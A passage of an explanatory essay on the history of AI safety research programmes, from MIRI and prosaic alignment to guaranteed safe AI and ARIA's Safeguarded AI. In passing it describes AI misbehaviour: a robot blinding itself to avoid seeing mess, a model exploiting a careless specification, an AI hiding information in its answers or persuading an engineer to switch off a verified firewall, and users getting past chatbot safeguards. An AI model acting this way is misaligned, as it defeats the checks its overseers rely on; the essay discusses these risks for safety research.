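In 2016 MIRI added an agenda for systems like the ones companies were already training. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed eight problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), including how to stop a system from causing large side effects and how to get it to act in ways its supervisors can assess. They called neural networks "powerful but opaque" but still wanted guarantees as strong as zero significant mistakes after an initial period of learning.

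Such guarantees were far off, as one method they hoped to extend shows. A "Knows What It Knows" learner keeps every hypothesis that fits its data and answers only when they all agree. In an old parable, an army trains a classifier on photographs of Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud, so the hypotheses "Soviet tanks" and "bright pictures" fit equally well. If a "Knows What It Knows" learner trained on those photographs saw an American tank in sunshine, it would ask a person, and the reply would rule out the brightness hypothesis.

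MIRI took up neural networks without lowering its standard of evidence. If the learner starts with 1,000 hypotheses and one of them is right, each question eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis, so it asks at most 999 questions and never makes a mistake. But even a network with 100 weights, each with two possible values, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, so the limit is too high to be useful. The guarantee also fails if none of the hypotheses is right.

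A month earlier, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to care about vases, or switch off its own vision to avoid seeing any mess. They also asked how the robot could explore safely, how people with little time to give feedback could supervise it, and how it would cope in a place unlike the one it had trained in.

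"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) proposed studying safety problems through experiments on existing machine learning systems, on the assumption that testing and better training could make real progress without a new theory of intelligence. Amodei's group and MIRI did not see each other as opposing camps. Taylor and colleagues at MIRI considered both agendas valuable and credited conversations with Christiano for some of their own topics. Both groups planned to work on learned systems, but only MIRI asked for guarantees of zero serious mistakes.

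### The argument for prosaic alignment

Christiano made the case for working on neural networks in November 2016. He used the word "prosaic" for an advanced AI built with known methods, and argued roughly as follows:

1. People might build an AI that can do what humans do without discovering anything new about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance at more than 10%, because learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that require understanding how to think.
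2. Nobody would know how to make such an AI safe. It would probably learn by reinforcement, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Programmers can calculate a company's profit and reward that, but they have no comparable way to reward doing what people actually want.
3. Building the AI would not supply the missing idea, since by definition it would not involve any new ideas. Having it might let researchers work several times faster, but they would still need to know what to work on.
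4. Researchers can therefore start now. Even if the right method depends on some unknown detail, they can guess the likeliest possibility. With three equally likely designs, knowing the answer in advance would speed up the work at most threefold.
5. The work would probably still be useful if people needed new ideas to build advanced AI, because they would use many of the same techniques. It also matters most if advanced AI arrives soon, when it is most likely to be prosaic.

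He concluded that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. Some people at MIRI considered the problem insoluble. He replied that this was a claim about every method anyone might ever think of, and that no existing argument for it was nearly rigorous enough. If it was true, he wanted strong evidence, because AI researchers would probably demand that before switching to another approach or agreeing to slow down.

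Someone could accept Christiano's whole argument and still think that a system of written rules would be much safer, because he did not claim that neural networks are easy to check.

Large language models have since made his starting point look far more likely than 10%. They have also weakened his claim that researchers would learn little from having the systems in front of them. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 safety researchers in 2023 and early 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models. Two of those seven thought the field should concentrate on that possibility regardless of how likely it was, because researchers can study how language models go wrong but cannot study a design that does not exist yet.

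### MIRI's alternative to gradient descent

According to MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018), its researchers had expected significant progress on learning values and tolerating errors, the two themes of the machine learning agenda, and little on how an AI can trust its successors. The opposite happened. By then MIRI had begun another programme, which *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) attributes to a changed view of the "strategic landscape".

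Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce error, and nobody chooses what the weights end up representing. MIRI wanted a method that would be as widely applicable but "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". Soares thought that even if existing systems became much more reliable, an advanced AI built on similar principles would still be "too opaque to align in practice".

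MIRI committed itself more heavily than any other safety organisation to the belief that people could not adequately check neural networks, but it was not returning to symbolic AI. Soares wanted parts of cognition to be transparent "without being GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", the nickname for the symbolic tradition. His team still favoured tools that logicians would recognise. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language built around mathematical functions, and often reasoned about it using type theory, a branch of logic that programmers use to rule out certain errors before a program runs.

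Soares did not require the new methods to compete with neural networks, and did not expect them to recognise pictures of cats any time soon, but he wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". MIRI kept the technical details secret.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares wrote that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen an inherently hard subject or started from a flawed theory. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

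Outsiders also can't tell why MIRI's approach failed, because MIRI did not publish the research. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a readable alternative to neural networks is possible. It is better evidence about why MIRI's leaders distrusted neural networks. The institute reported that losing hope in its own approach "hasn't reduced our pessimism about the field of alternatives". If the main reason for their distrust had been that they had a rival method to promote, it should have faded when they gave up on that method.

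### A bet that networks have readable parts

At OpenAI, Olah was working from the hypothesis that gradient descent produces networks people can understand. He and his colleagues explained it in a March 2020 essay, *Zoom In*, which compared their work to the first use of microscopes in biology. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks represent features, such as a curve or a wheel; weights connect these features into "circuits" that a person can follow; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

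One of their examples was a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to cars. Its strongest connections came from units that detected windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part. A person could read those weights as something close to a rule, "windows above wheels means car", although nobody had written it. They also found units that did not fit such a rule, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

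If all three claims are right, people can inspect a network after training and do not need a different kind of AI. If networks have circuits but do not share them, researchers must start again with each model. Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and extended the work to language models there.

His allegiance was to neural networks. Hinton and LeCun were content, for many purposes, with testing them, but he, like MIRI, wanted to see inside a system before trusting it. He and MIRI disagreed about whether training leaves anything inside that people can understand, a question experiments can help settle.

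### Two groups that crossed the line

The founders of Conjecture, a London company, had good reason to be loyal to neural networks. Connor Leahy and Sid Black, who started it with Gabriel Alfour in 2022, came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained large language models and gave the weights away. By that December, Alfour was pessimistic because he thought companies were racing each other, alignment was hard in ways people handle badly, and little time remained.

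Two months later, Leahy and Alfour proposed "cognitive emulation". They objected to handing a task to one enormous network that produces an answer by unknown means. They called the unexplained part of such a system "magic" and wanted to use as little of it as possible. Their system would imitate human reasoning in steps that people could follow, and its builders would know in advance what it could not do. Leahy and Alfour expected a system that stayed within human abilities to be easier to control, because people have long experience of managing those abilities.

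A bridge designer built this way might have one part that lists the loads, another that calculates the size of each beam, and another that compares the results with the building code. An engineer could check every part's output, and no part would be able to order steel. This would combine inspection with construction. But any part that is a neural network could still make an unexplained mistake, and a part that writes out its reasoning may have reached its answer in some other way. The proposal, which Leahy and Alfour called "naive" in its title, described a goal but offered no working system to show that builders could reach it.

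Christiano moved in the opposite direction. After leading work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, he founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 to work mainly on theory. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* describes his research there as an attempt to find "a new proof system" that would explain a model's behaviour. He and his colleagues called these explanations heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs because they presume two things are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

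A tiny hypothetical network has five inputs, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Unit A switches on when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all 1, and unit B switches on when inputs 3, 4 and 5 are all 1, so each is on one time in eight. The network sounds an alarm when both units are on. If we assume that A and B are independent, the alarm should sound 1/8 × 1/8 of the time, or once in 64 cases.

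Then someone notices that both units use input 3. Both are on only when all five inputs are 1, so the alarm sounds in one case out of 32. The first estimate was half the true figure, and nothing in the calculation revealed the error. A proof would never need such a revision, but a proof about a large network may be impossible to find. Researchers can instead start with a rough estimate and improve it as they discover more of the network's structure.

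The main attraction of an estimate based on a model's weights is that it could in principle detect failures too rare to find by testing, such as a terrible response to one input in a billion. Christiano's group also hoped to explain why a model behaves well in training, so that people could notice when it produces the same good-looking behaviour for a different reason. Finding such explanations for a real language model is an enormous task.

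Two men who had trained some of the best-known open networks began looking for a more restricted design. The researcher who had argued for accepting neural networks also changed direction and sought something close to proof.

### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, then turned to policy. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave the reasons in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024). MIRI's leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously than the leaders expected, so the leaders now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

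A note in the update dissents from the decision, arguing that research is what MIRI does best and that it should do more experiments and help develop safety standards. Yudkowsky and Soares had concluded, more drastically, that people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence and should first find ways to enhance themselves.

In 2024 MIRI also closed its agent foundations team, the last large piece of the 2014 programme. In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a staff member who thought the team's research did more good than harm said the leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it. Team member abramdemski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* having been out of work for a little over a month. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) described its main work as communications and governance, with "a small amount" of technical alignment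 research.

### Other explanations for the choices

Expectations about when advanced AI would arrive clearly mattered, but they did not determine which programme people chose. Soares cited urgency as a reason to start the search for a new foundation in 2018 and to stop it in 2020. Christiano argued for working on neural networks because advanced AI might arrive early. Urgency favours research on networks if people can make them safe and a halt if they can't, so it does not explain why people disagreed about whether networks could be made safe.

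The researchers' forecasts also differed less than their programmes did. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was nine years and the mean was 14.6. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. His later dates fit his choice of slow theoretical work, though he and MIRI's researchers may have been forecasting different things.

Funders do not explain MIRI's changes well. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, roughly two-thirds of that year's donations. In the same report that announced the failure, MIRI said it had enough money to skip its winter fundraiser. In 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, without knowing how many past donors would support its policy work. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured a $1.6 million matching grant, against a target of $6 million. The large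 gifts reported in MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) came well after the change of direction.

Money affected how much MIRI could attempt. Since 2015 it had wanted to run several programmes at once, but it waited until it could support a larger team.

Skills explain more of MIRI's choice of programmes. Soares wrote that until its new programme began, MIRI only knew how to speed up its research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. The new programme made room for engineers, but mostly for those who liked the same kind of problem. A shortage of machine learning skills would have been fairly cheap to fix. *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* describes a scheme in which MIRI paid people to study machine learning for three months.

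Soares also thought that most people at MIRI shared a taste for getting the foundations right, and said that "many of us came in with this taste". This is direct evidence that people who already wanted a theory joined an institute that was looking for one. It is harder to find evidence that working at MIRI changed what its researchers would accept as proof of safety. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI after an internship with Christiano at OpenAI, and said that his beliefs had not substantially changed. In 2020, while MIRI's leaders were giving up on their alternative to gradient descent, he published an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI with prosaic methods.

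Access to large models influenced where some of the work took place. As the most capable language models became private, only researchers at Anthropic could study the weights of that company's models. But Olah's group began with an image network that anyone could download, Christiano left a company that had large models, and Conjecture's founders knew how to train their own.

### Why neurosymbolic designs drew little safety work

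Neurosymbolic systems look like an obvious compromise for people worried about opaque networks. An internet forum discussion titled *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* used the example of HOUDINI, a system that searches for short programs whose parts are trainable neural networks.

Such a system might count the pictures of the digit 5 in a pile by finding a program that applies a recogniser to each picture and adds up the results. A person can read this program and see that it covers every picture once. But the recogniser, which is the part that needs checking, is still a neural network, and reading the program does not show whether it has learned the digit 5 or something else.

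The strongest answer in the discussion was that nobody knew of a neurosymbolic design meaningfully safer than an ordinary neural network. That fits the behaviour of both groups of safety researchers. MIRI's leaders thought, as Yudkowsky had argued since the 1990s, that symbols would not make a system understandable, and those who followed Christiano's argument wanted to work on the systems companies were likely to build.

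Others in the discussion blamed funding. One participant estimated that 77% of venture funding went to existing AI approaches, and doubted that a small company could overtake the large ones with a different design. Another replied that investors would back any design with strong safety guarantees, and that researchers had avoided the work because it looked too daunting. Both views are opinions, but MIRI's experience supports the second. MIRI found money and staff for an alternative to gradient descent that promised no commercial product, and lost hope in it while it still had funds.

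The participant who knew of no safer design still thought the lack of research into one was a big mistake. Few safety researchers have tried to develop one, although the UK's programme on guaranteed safety later did. The lack of a good design is therefore only modest evidence that none exists. The neglect may sustain itself, as the lack of checks on expert systems did in the 1980s.

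## Guaranteed safe AI, the objections to it and its change of course

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues (2024) proposed a family of approaches they called guaranteed safe AI. The AI could be a neural network that nobody can read, but a separate program would have to prove each of its plans safe before the AI could act. One version was already funded through a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple was running at ARIA, a research funding agency of the British government.

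### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI spent months testing one version of ChatGPT, and users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers hope theory will make AI safer, as it did bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood bridges better.

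Their design adds three parts to the AI:

- A world model describes mathematically what could happen after each action.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier calculates how well a plan meets the specification, according to the world model, and produces a proof that other people can check.

Suppose an AI controls the gate of a reservoir that overflows at 10 metres. The water is at 8 metres. The AI proposes to keep the gate shut for eight hours, to save water for generating electricity, and then open it for four hours.

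The world model has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows how much it will rain, so the engineers assume only that rain adds between 0 and 0.2 metres an hour, without saying which amounts are more likely. They know more about the gate, which fails to open one time in 10,000 and otherwise lets out 0.15 metres an hour. For any situation and action, the model therefore gives a set of probability distributions, one for each amount of rain.

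The specification gives every plan a score between 0 and 1. Here the score is the probability that the water stays below 10 metres for twelve hours, and the operators require at least 0.999.

The verifier uses the worst-case rainfall. After eight hours the water could reach 9.6 metres. If the gate then opens, the level rises by at most 0.05 metres an hour, to 9.8. If the gate sticks, the level could reach 10.4 and the reservoir would overflow. The verifier reports a score between 0.9999 and 1, so the plan passes. A plan to keep the gate shut for all twelve hours would fail, because heavy rain alone would then be enough to cause a flood.

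None of this involves looking inside the AI. The verifier would make the same calculations for a plan from an expert system or a person, just as Rushby's program could check an aircraft's balance no matter who had planned the loading.

But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. If ε is one in 1,000 per hour, the model will hold for all twelve hours with a probability of at least about 98.8%. With the risk from the gate included, the operators can be sure only that the chance of a flood is below about 1.2%. Possible mistakes in the model contribute more than a hundred times as much to that figure as the gate's unreliability does.

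To get the total below one in 1,000, the operators would have to know that the model goes wrong in no more than about one hour in 13,000. Even that rate would guarantee only about a 50% chance of the model going a whole year without failing. These figures are pessimistic, because a wrong model doesn't always cause a flood. The designers also want a monitor that compares predictions with measurements and switches control to a simple backup when they disagree. For example, if the water rose by 0.3 metres in an hour, the backup could open the gate at once.

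Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none to a model proved consistent with the laws of physics, with a neural network that simulates the world in between. Verifiers range from no checking to a proof short enough for people to read, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that researchers might instead use mechanistic interpretability to prove things about the AI's own workings, but they suspect that a readable world model will often be easier to build, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

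### Who signed it

If researchers divided neatly into symbolic and connectionist camps, a paper demanding proofs should have come from the symbolic one. Its authors had worked in many fields:

| Earlier field | Authors |
|---|---|
| Formal verification and related methods | Alessandro Abate, Clark Barrett, Sanjit Seshia, Jeannette Wing |
| Logic, knowledge and causation | Joseph Halpern |
| Probabilistic AI and models of human thought | Stuart Russell, Joshua Tenenbaum, Tan Zhi-Xuan |
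| Neural networks | Yoshua Bengio, Christian Szegedy |
| Physics | Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro |
| Safety of robots and self-driving vehicles | Ding Zhao |
| AI safety research and its organisation | Nora Ammann, David Dalrymple, Ben Goldhaber, Joar Skalse |

A background in neural networks doesn't stop someone from wanting proof. Bengio shared a Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, yet he endorsed a standard that neither of them has asked for. Szegedy designed influential image-recognition networks at Google before he turned to machine-written proofs. The paper came about partly because Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple found at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park that they had similar plans.

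The authors' allegiances are easier to see in the parts they offered to build. Seshia and Wing had each published a programme for verified AI. Tenenbaum's field supplied probabilistic programs, which the paper recommends for world models. Bengio wanted to train neural networks to estimate how likely each theory of the world is, and Szegedy wanted language models to translate the mathematical literature into formal logic. The authors agreed that a guarantee was needed, and each contributed a tool from their own tradition. They could sign without giving up that tradition because the design has room for all of these tools.

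The authors also acknowledge a predecessor from symbolic AI, the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. They call it arguably the first system with separate parts for modelling the world, specifying a goal and checking the result.

The list of authors can't show how common their view was, because people who disagreed did not become authors. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had spent much of a PhD on software correctness, attended the workshop where the paper was drafted but declined an offer to be an author, and became one of its main critics.

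### The claim that there is only one path

The year before, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had argued in *Provably safe systems* for a stronger requirement, that every powerful deployed AI consist of code that carries a proof of its own safety and run on hardware that can run only such code. AI would discover the algorithms and write the code and the proofs. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and AI would not be allowed to write the proof checker.

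They did not expect the final code to be a neural network, since the inside of a language model looks "far too messy" to verify. "The black box helps for learning, not for execution," they wrote. They thought networks were powerful because they learned well, and that ordinary software could do the same job once a network had found a good algorithm.

Tegmark described a toy version in a 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*. His team trained a network to add numbers, used an automatic method to turn what it had learned into Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers, including ones absent from the training data. This avoids the weakness of older methods for extracting rules from networks, because people can use the code instead of the network. However, programmers could have written code for addition themselves.

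The plan depends on AI to find the proofs, because people are too slow. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which people verified only with "gargantuan effort". Finding a proof means searching through possible sequences of steps. If a proof has forty steps with two choices at each, there are about a trillion sequences. Splitting it into two separate proofs of twenty steps leaves about a million for each. Checking a finished proof is far easier, and one program that does it is only 300 lines long. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore accept a checked proof even from an AI they did not trust.

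Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that this is the only path rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from the one that troubled MIRI. By this theorem, any statement true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently clever AI may find.

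The conclusion is correct in principle, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. A device with 100 switches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and checking them all would count as a proof. Such a device might be safe even though nobody can prove it. An attacker might also be unable to find a flaw that exists, as people assume when they rely on encryption. The lack of a known proof is therefore much weaker evidence of danger than it would be if no proof existed.

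Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate this. They grant that a system could be safe without a written proof, but reply that people would then have to rely on evidence that a hostile AI could fake. This is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that every approach without one leads to disaster. It shows only that a guarantee requires proof, which is close to true by definition.

They also suggest why other people accept black boxes: "some younger researchers seem to subconsciously equate AI with neural networks". Omohundro later blamed a 1979 paper, in which three computer scientists expressed scepticism about formal verification, for setting the field back by decades. He probably overstates the paper's influence, since verification was also laborious and expensive. LeCun has the opposite complaint, that a preference for proof held back neural networks for more than ten years.

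### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published in August 2024, is the most detailed criticism. It starts from the fact that proofs apply to symbols, whereas people want guarantees about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out certain failures caused by bugs in the code, but it did not cover a short circuit or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

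Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson thought such a proof would require simulating years of a new virus's effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered twenty minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same detail would take up over a million petabytes.

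Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that no model is a perfect copy of the world, but argued that a model can be accurate without being exact. The engineers at the reservoir don't need to predict the rain if they are right that it adds no more than 0.2 metres an hour. She also suggested that scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins would let it into a human cell, without simulating the rest of the body.

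This works only if someone can find a limit that is both true and useful. An engineer could assume that rain might add 5 metres an hour, which is certainly safe, but then no plan would pass. Ammann accepts that her test for viruses would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds replied that it was "risible" to claim that useful limits of this kind are feasible in the cases that matter. Neither had a working example to settle the question.

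Omohundro answered more simply that a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. He said that he and Tegmark had never proposed a machine that works out which DNA is safe. Engineers might be able to build a machine restricted to a list much sooner, but this narrows what the earlier papers had promised. In 2023, he and Tegmark had written that AI would not synthesise biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and one example in the 2024 paper is an agent that verifies the risk of each sequence. Dickson therefore had some reason to read them as he did. With a list, engineers would prove that the machine makes only approved sequences, but a panel of experts would still judge whether those sequences are safe, as doctors judged MYCIN.

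Dickson also expected any guarantees to cover only short periods, as the reservoir figures suggest. Ammann replied that short guarantees can still be useful. If the backup can always rescue the reservoir while the water is below a certain level, the verifier only has to show that the next few steps will keep the water below that level, and it can repeat the check before each new step. The proof then depends on the backup, which can be much simpler than the AI.

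### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to specify what the verifier should forbid. Dickson's example is a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and the chatbot's makers can't know whether a user will post its answer online or put it in a political speech.

Dalrymple and colleagues see the difficulty and discuss a definition of harm based on causal models. An action harms someone if it leaves them below some default level of wellbeing and a different action would have left them better off. Suppose a drug leaves a patient's wellbeing at 0.6, when it would have been 0.7 without the drug. The drug did harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. The mathematics is precise in both cases, but the answer depends on a default that someone has to choose. Dalrymple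 and colleagues write that applying the definition in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Ammann responded by limiting where the method should be used. She considers it suitable for well-understood areas, such as electrical grids and supply chains, where engineers can list the states to avoid. She doesn't think it's promising for building safe chatbots, because language is too open a domain to specify safety formally. The method also doesn't aim to make guarantees about large AI models themselves. So Ammann, who helped develop the approach, agrees with its critics that it can't verify a large language model, at least in the sense most people would understand.

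Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the urgent need for guarantees on powerful AI when asked why it matters. He acknowledged that the two arguments often come from different advocates. In an October 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he had argued that proving a system safe relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit" and someone still has to show that the model matches reality (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024).

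Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs are at least written down. This is a real advantage, because a regulator can look at the reservoir model, see the figure of 0.2 metres, and ask for the rainfall records. It is much harder to find out what assumptions about rain are built into a trained network. But the advantage comes from being able to inspect the assumptions, and the proof's value depends on that.

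Hatfield-Dodds calls himself a supporter of formal verification as part of a wider set of methods, and he maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its stated rules. He therefore doesn't fit the picture of a connectionist who dislikes proof. He was working at Anthropic, which sells the kind of model these methods can't verify, but he said he was speaking only for himself. His doubts match his experience of the gaps between a program's stated rules, the program itself and the world.

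Dickson still worried that a buyer could not easily tell whether a proof described the machine in front of them, since the factory could have added a hidden circuit. Ammann suggested cryptographic seals and tamper-resistant hardware. A year later she still listed the problem among those that ARIA's programme needed to solve.

### Where ARIA's £59 million went

ARIA was interested in proof from the start. Its early paper *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024) included *Provably safe systems* in its reading list, along with work on language models that write formal mathematics. The programme that followed, Safeguarded AI, had three strands. Some teams would develop languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Others would train AI to use those tools, and a third group would apply the results to real problems.

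The programme's original thesis also had a political aim. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Such a demonstration would help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that allows an action only if it passes verification.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and that outside measurements supported this impression. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. When he mentioned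 this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the strand immediately.

Ammann, who took over as programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. It moved the £18 million intended for machine learning, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the tools. Ammann gave a second reason for the change, which was that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

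Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the public internet. About ten years earlier, an American military programme had put verified software on real systems, including a helicopter, and the software had withstood sustained attempts to break in. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, was about to become ARIA's chief executive, which may have made the new direction easier to adopt. Dalrymple's stated reasons for it were that information technology projects get results faster and that AI was leaving less time.

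ARIA's change of course is useful evidence about allegiance because its leaders said which facts had changed their minds. They stopped funding neural networks because the field had progressed, and spent the money on tools for proof instead. ARIA said that its conviction in the vision "remains unchanged", so it changed its method and first application but kept its standard of evidence, much as MIRI kept asking for near-certainty when it took up machine learning in 2016.

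The change also moved the programme away from restricting what a powerful AI can do, the problem that made it sound important. A gatekeeper would impose such restrictions, whereas a verified firewall protects a power station from attackers, human or AI, without limiting the AI itself. In the discussion of Ammann's replies, a critic and another participant had made reasonable points about different dangers. The critic said that better software security would be welcome but was "not really an AI safety agenda". The other participant answered that a safe AI is little help if someone can steal a copy and misuse it.

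### Cheaper proofs, the same specifications

The optimists were right that AI would quickly get better at proofs. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in *Provably Safe AI* (2024) that many researchers in the area expected AI to match people with PhDs at proving theorems within about two years. Tegmark reported in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that, by November 2025, AI could write verified code with a success rate of 82% in Dafny, a language designed for the purpose, but only 27% in Lean, which mathematicians use to check proofs.

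In early 2025, Ammann reported that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem proving, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Later that year, Tegmark reported that the success rate for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96%, also in one year.

These gains weaken one practical objection to guaranteed safe AI, that the proofs take too much skilled labour. They help much less with writing the specifications. In a theorem-proving benchmark, someone has already written down exactly what the AI has to prove, but there is no agreed, exact statement of what counts as harming a person.

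Even for simple software, a specification can leave out something the programmer wants. Suppose a programmer asks for a verified program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a correct proof will confirm it. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on ARIA's tools, partly because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. The checker does make it harder to cheat on the proof, but a model rewarded for verified programs could still learn to exploit a careless specification.

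Quick proofs can help people find such mistakes. A programmer could ask whether the specification allows an empty output and get an answer almost immediately. AI can also search for strange plans that meet the specification. ARIA is paying for such tools to show people surprising cases and hidden assumptions, because Ammann expects that, as proofs get easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". But the search covers only what is in the world model. If people are camping in the dry riverbed below the reservoir, opening the gate could drown them, and a verifier will not detect the danger if the engineers left the campers out of the model. ONCOCIN's checker had the same limit in 1982, when it could find a missing dose but could not check whether a dose was right.

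Dickson had predicted roughly this. He expected AI to help with proofs, but thought modelling and specification were harder problems, and expected major help with those only from an AI far beyond human ability, if at all. His forecast about modelling looks less secure now that AI is advancing so quickly, but better scores at theorem proving are not evidence against it.

AI-written proofs of this kind are also about what an AI produced rather than the AI itself. When a language model writes a theorem or a firewall, the checker examines the finished product, so nobody has to trust the model. This is an excellent way to use an AI whose internal workings nobody can interpret, provided that the AI affects the world only through the checked product. A chatbot's product is conversation, and one of Ammann's readers, who had studied how to generate programs automatically, asked how anyone would specify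 that an AI must not exploit human psychology.

For narrow tasks, Ammann had suggested that the verifier also require a proof that there is only one correct answer. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it could send at most one bit of hidden information each time. Few useful conversations have only one correct reply, so this defence would rarely apply to them. A language model could write a perfectly verified firewall and then persuade an engineer to switch it off, without invalidating the proof.

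## What mathematics says about proving properties of rules and of networks

Researchers in both traditions make claims about checking AI systems that sound like mathematical facts. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (Mind Matters, 2020) that AI systems built from human expertise were "explicitly designed and easily understood". On the connectionist side, Aytekin argues in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) that an exact translation into a tree makes networks "interpretable by design". A logician and a neural network researcher have to accept the same proof even if they hoped for different results, so theorems can help separate disputes about facts from differences in allegiance.

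### A proof that a car will brake

Many proofs about neural networks concern a common unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU(3) is 3, and ReLU(−3) is 0. Suppose a car's network receives the distance *d* to an obstacle, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres, and calculates

*y* = ReLU(20 − *d*) − ReLU(10 − *d*).

The car brakes if *y* exceeds 5. There are infinitely many distances between 0 and 10, so nobody can try them all.

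A quick way to look for a proof is to find the lowest and highest output of each unit. The first unit's output is between 10 and 20, and the second's is between 0 and 10, so *y* is at least 10 − 10 = 0 and at most 20 − 0 = 20. This doesn't prove the property, because the range includes values below 5. The bounds are correct but loose, since they combine the first unit's output at 10 metres with the second unit's output at 0 metres.

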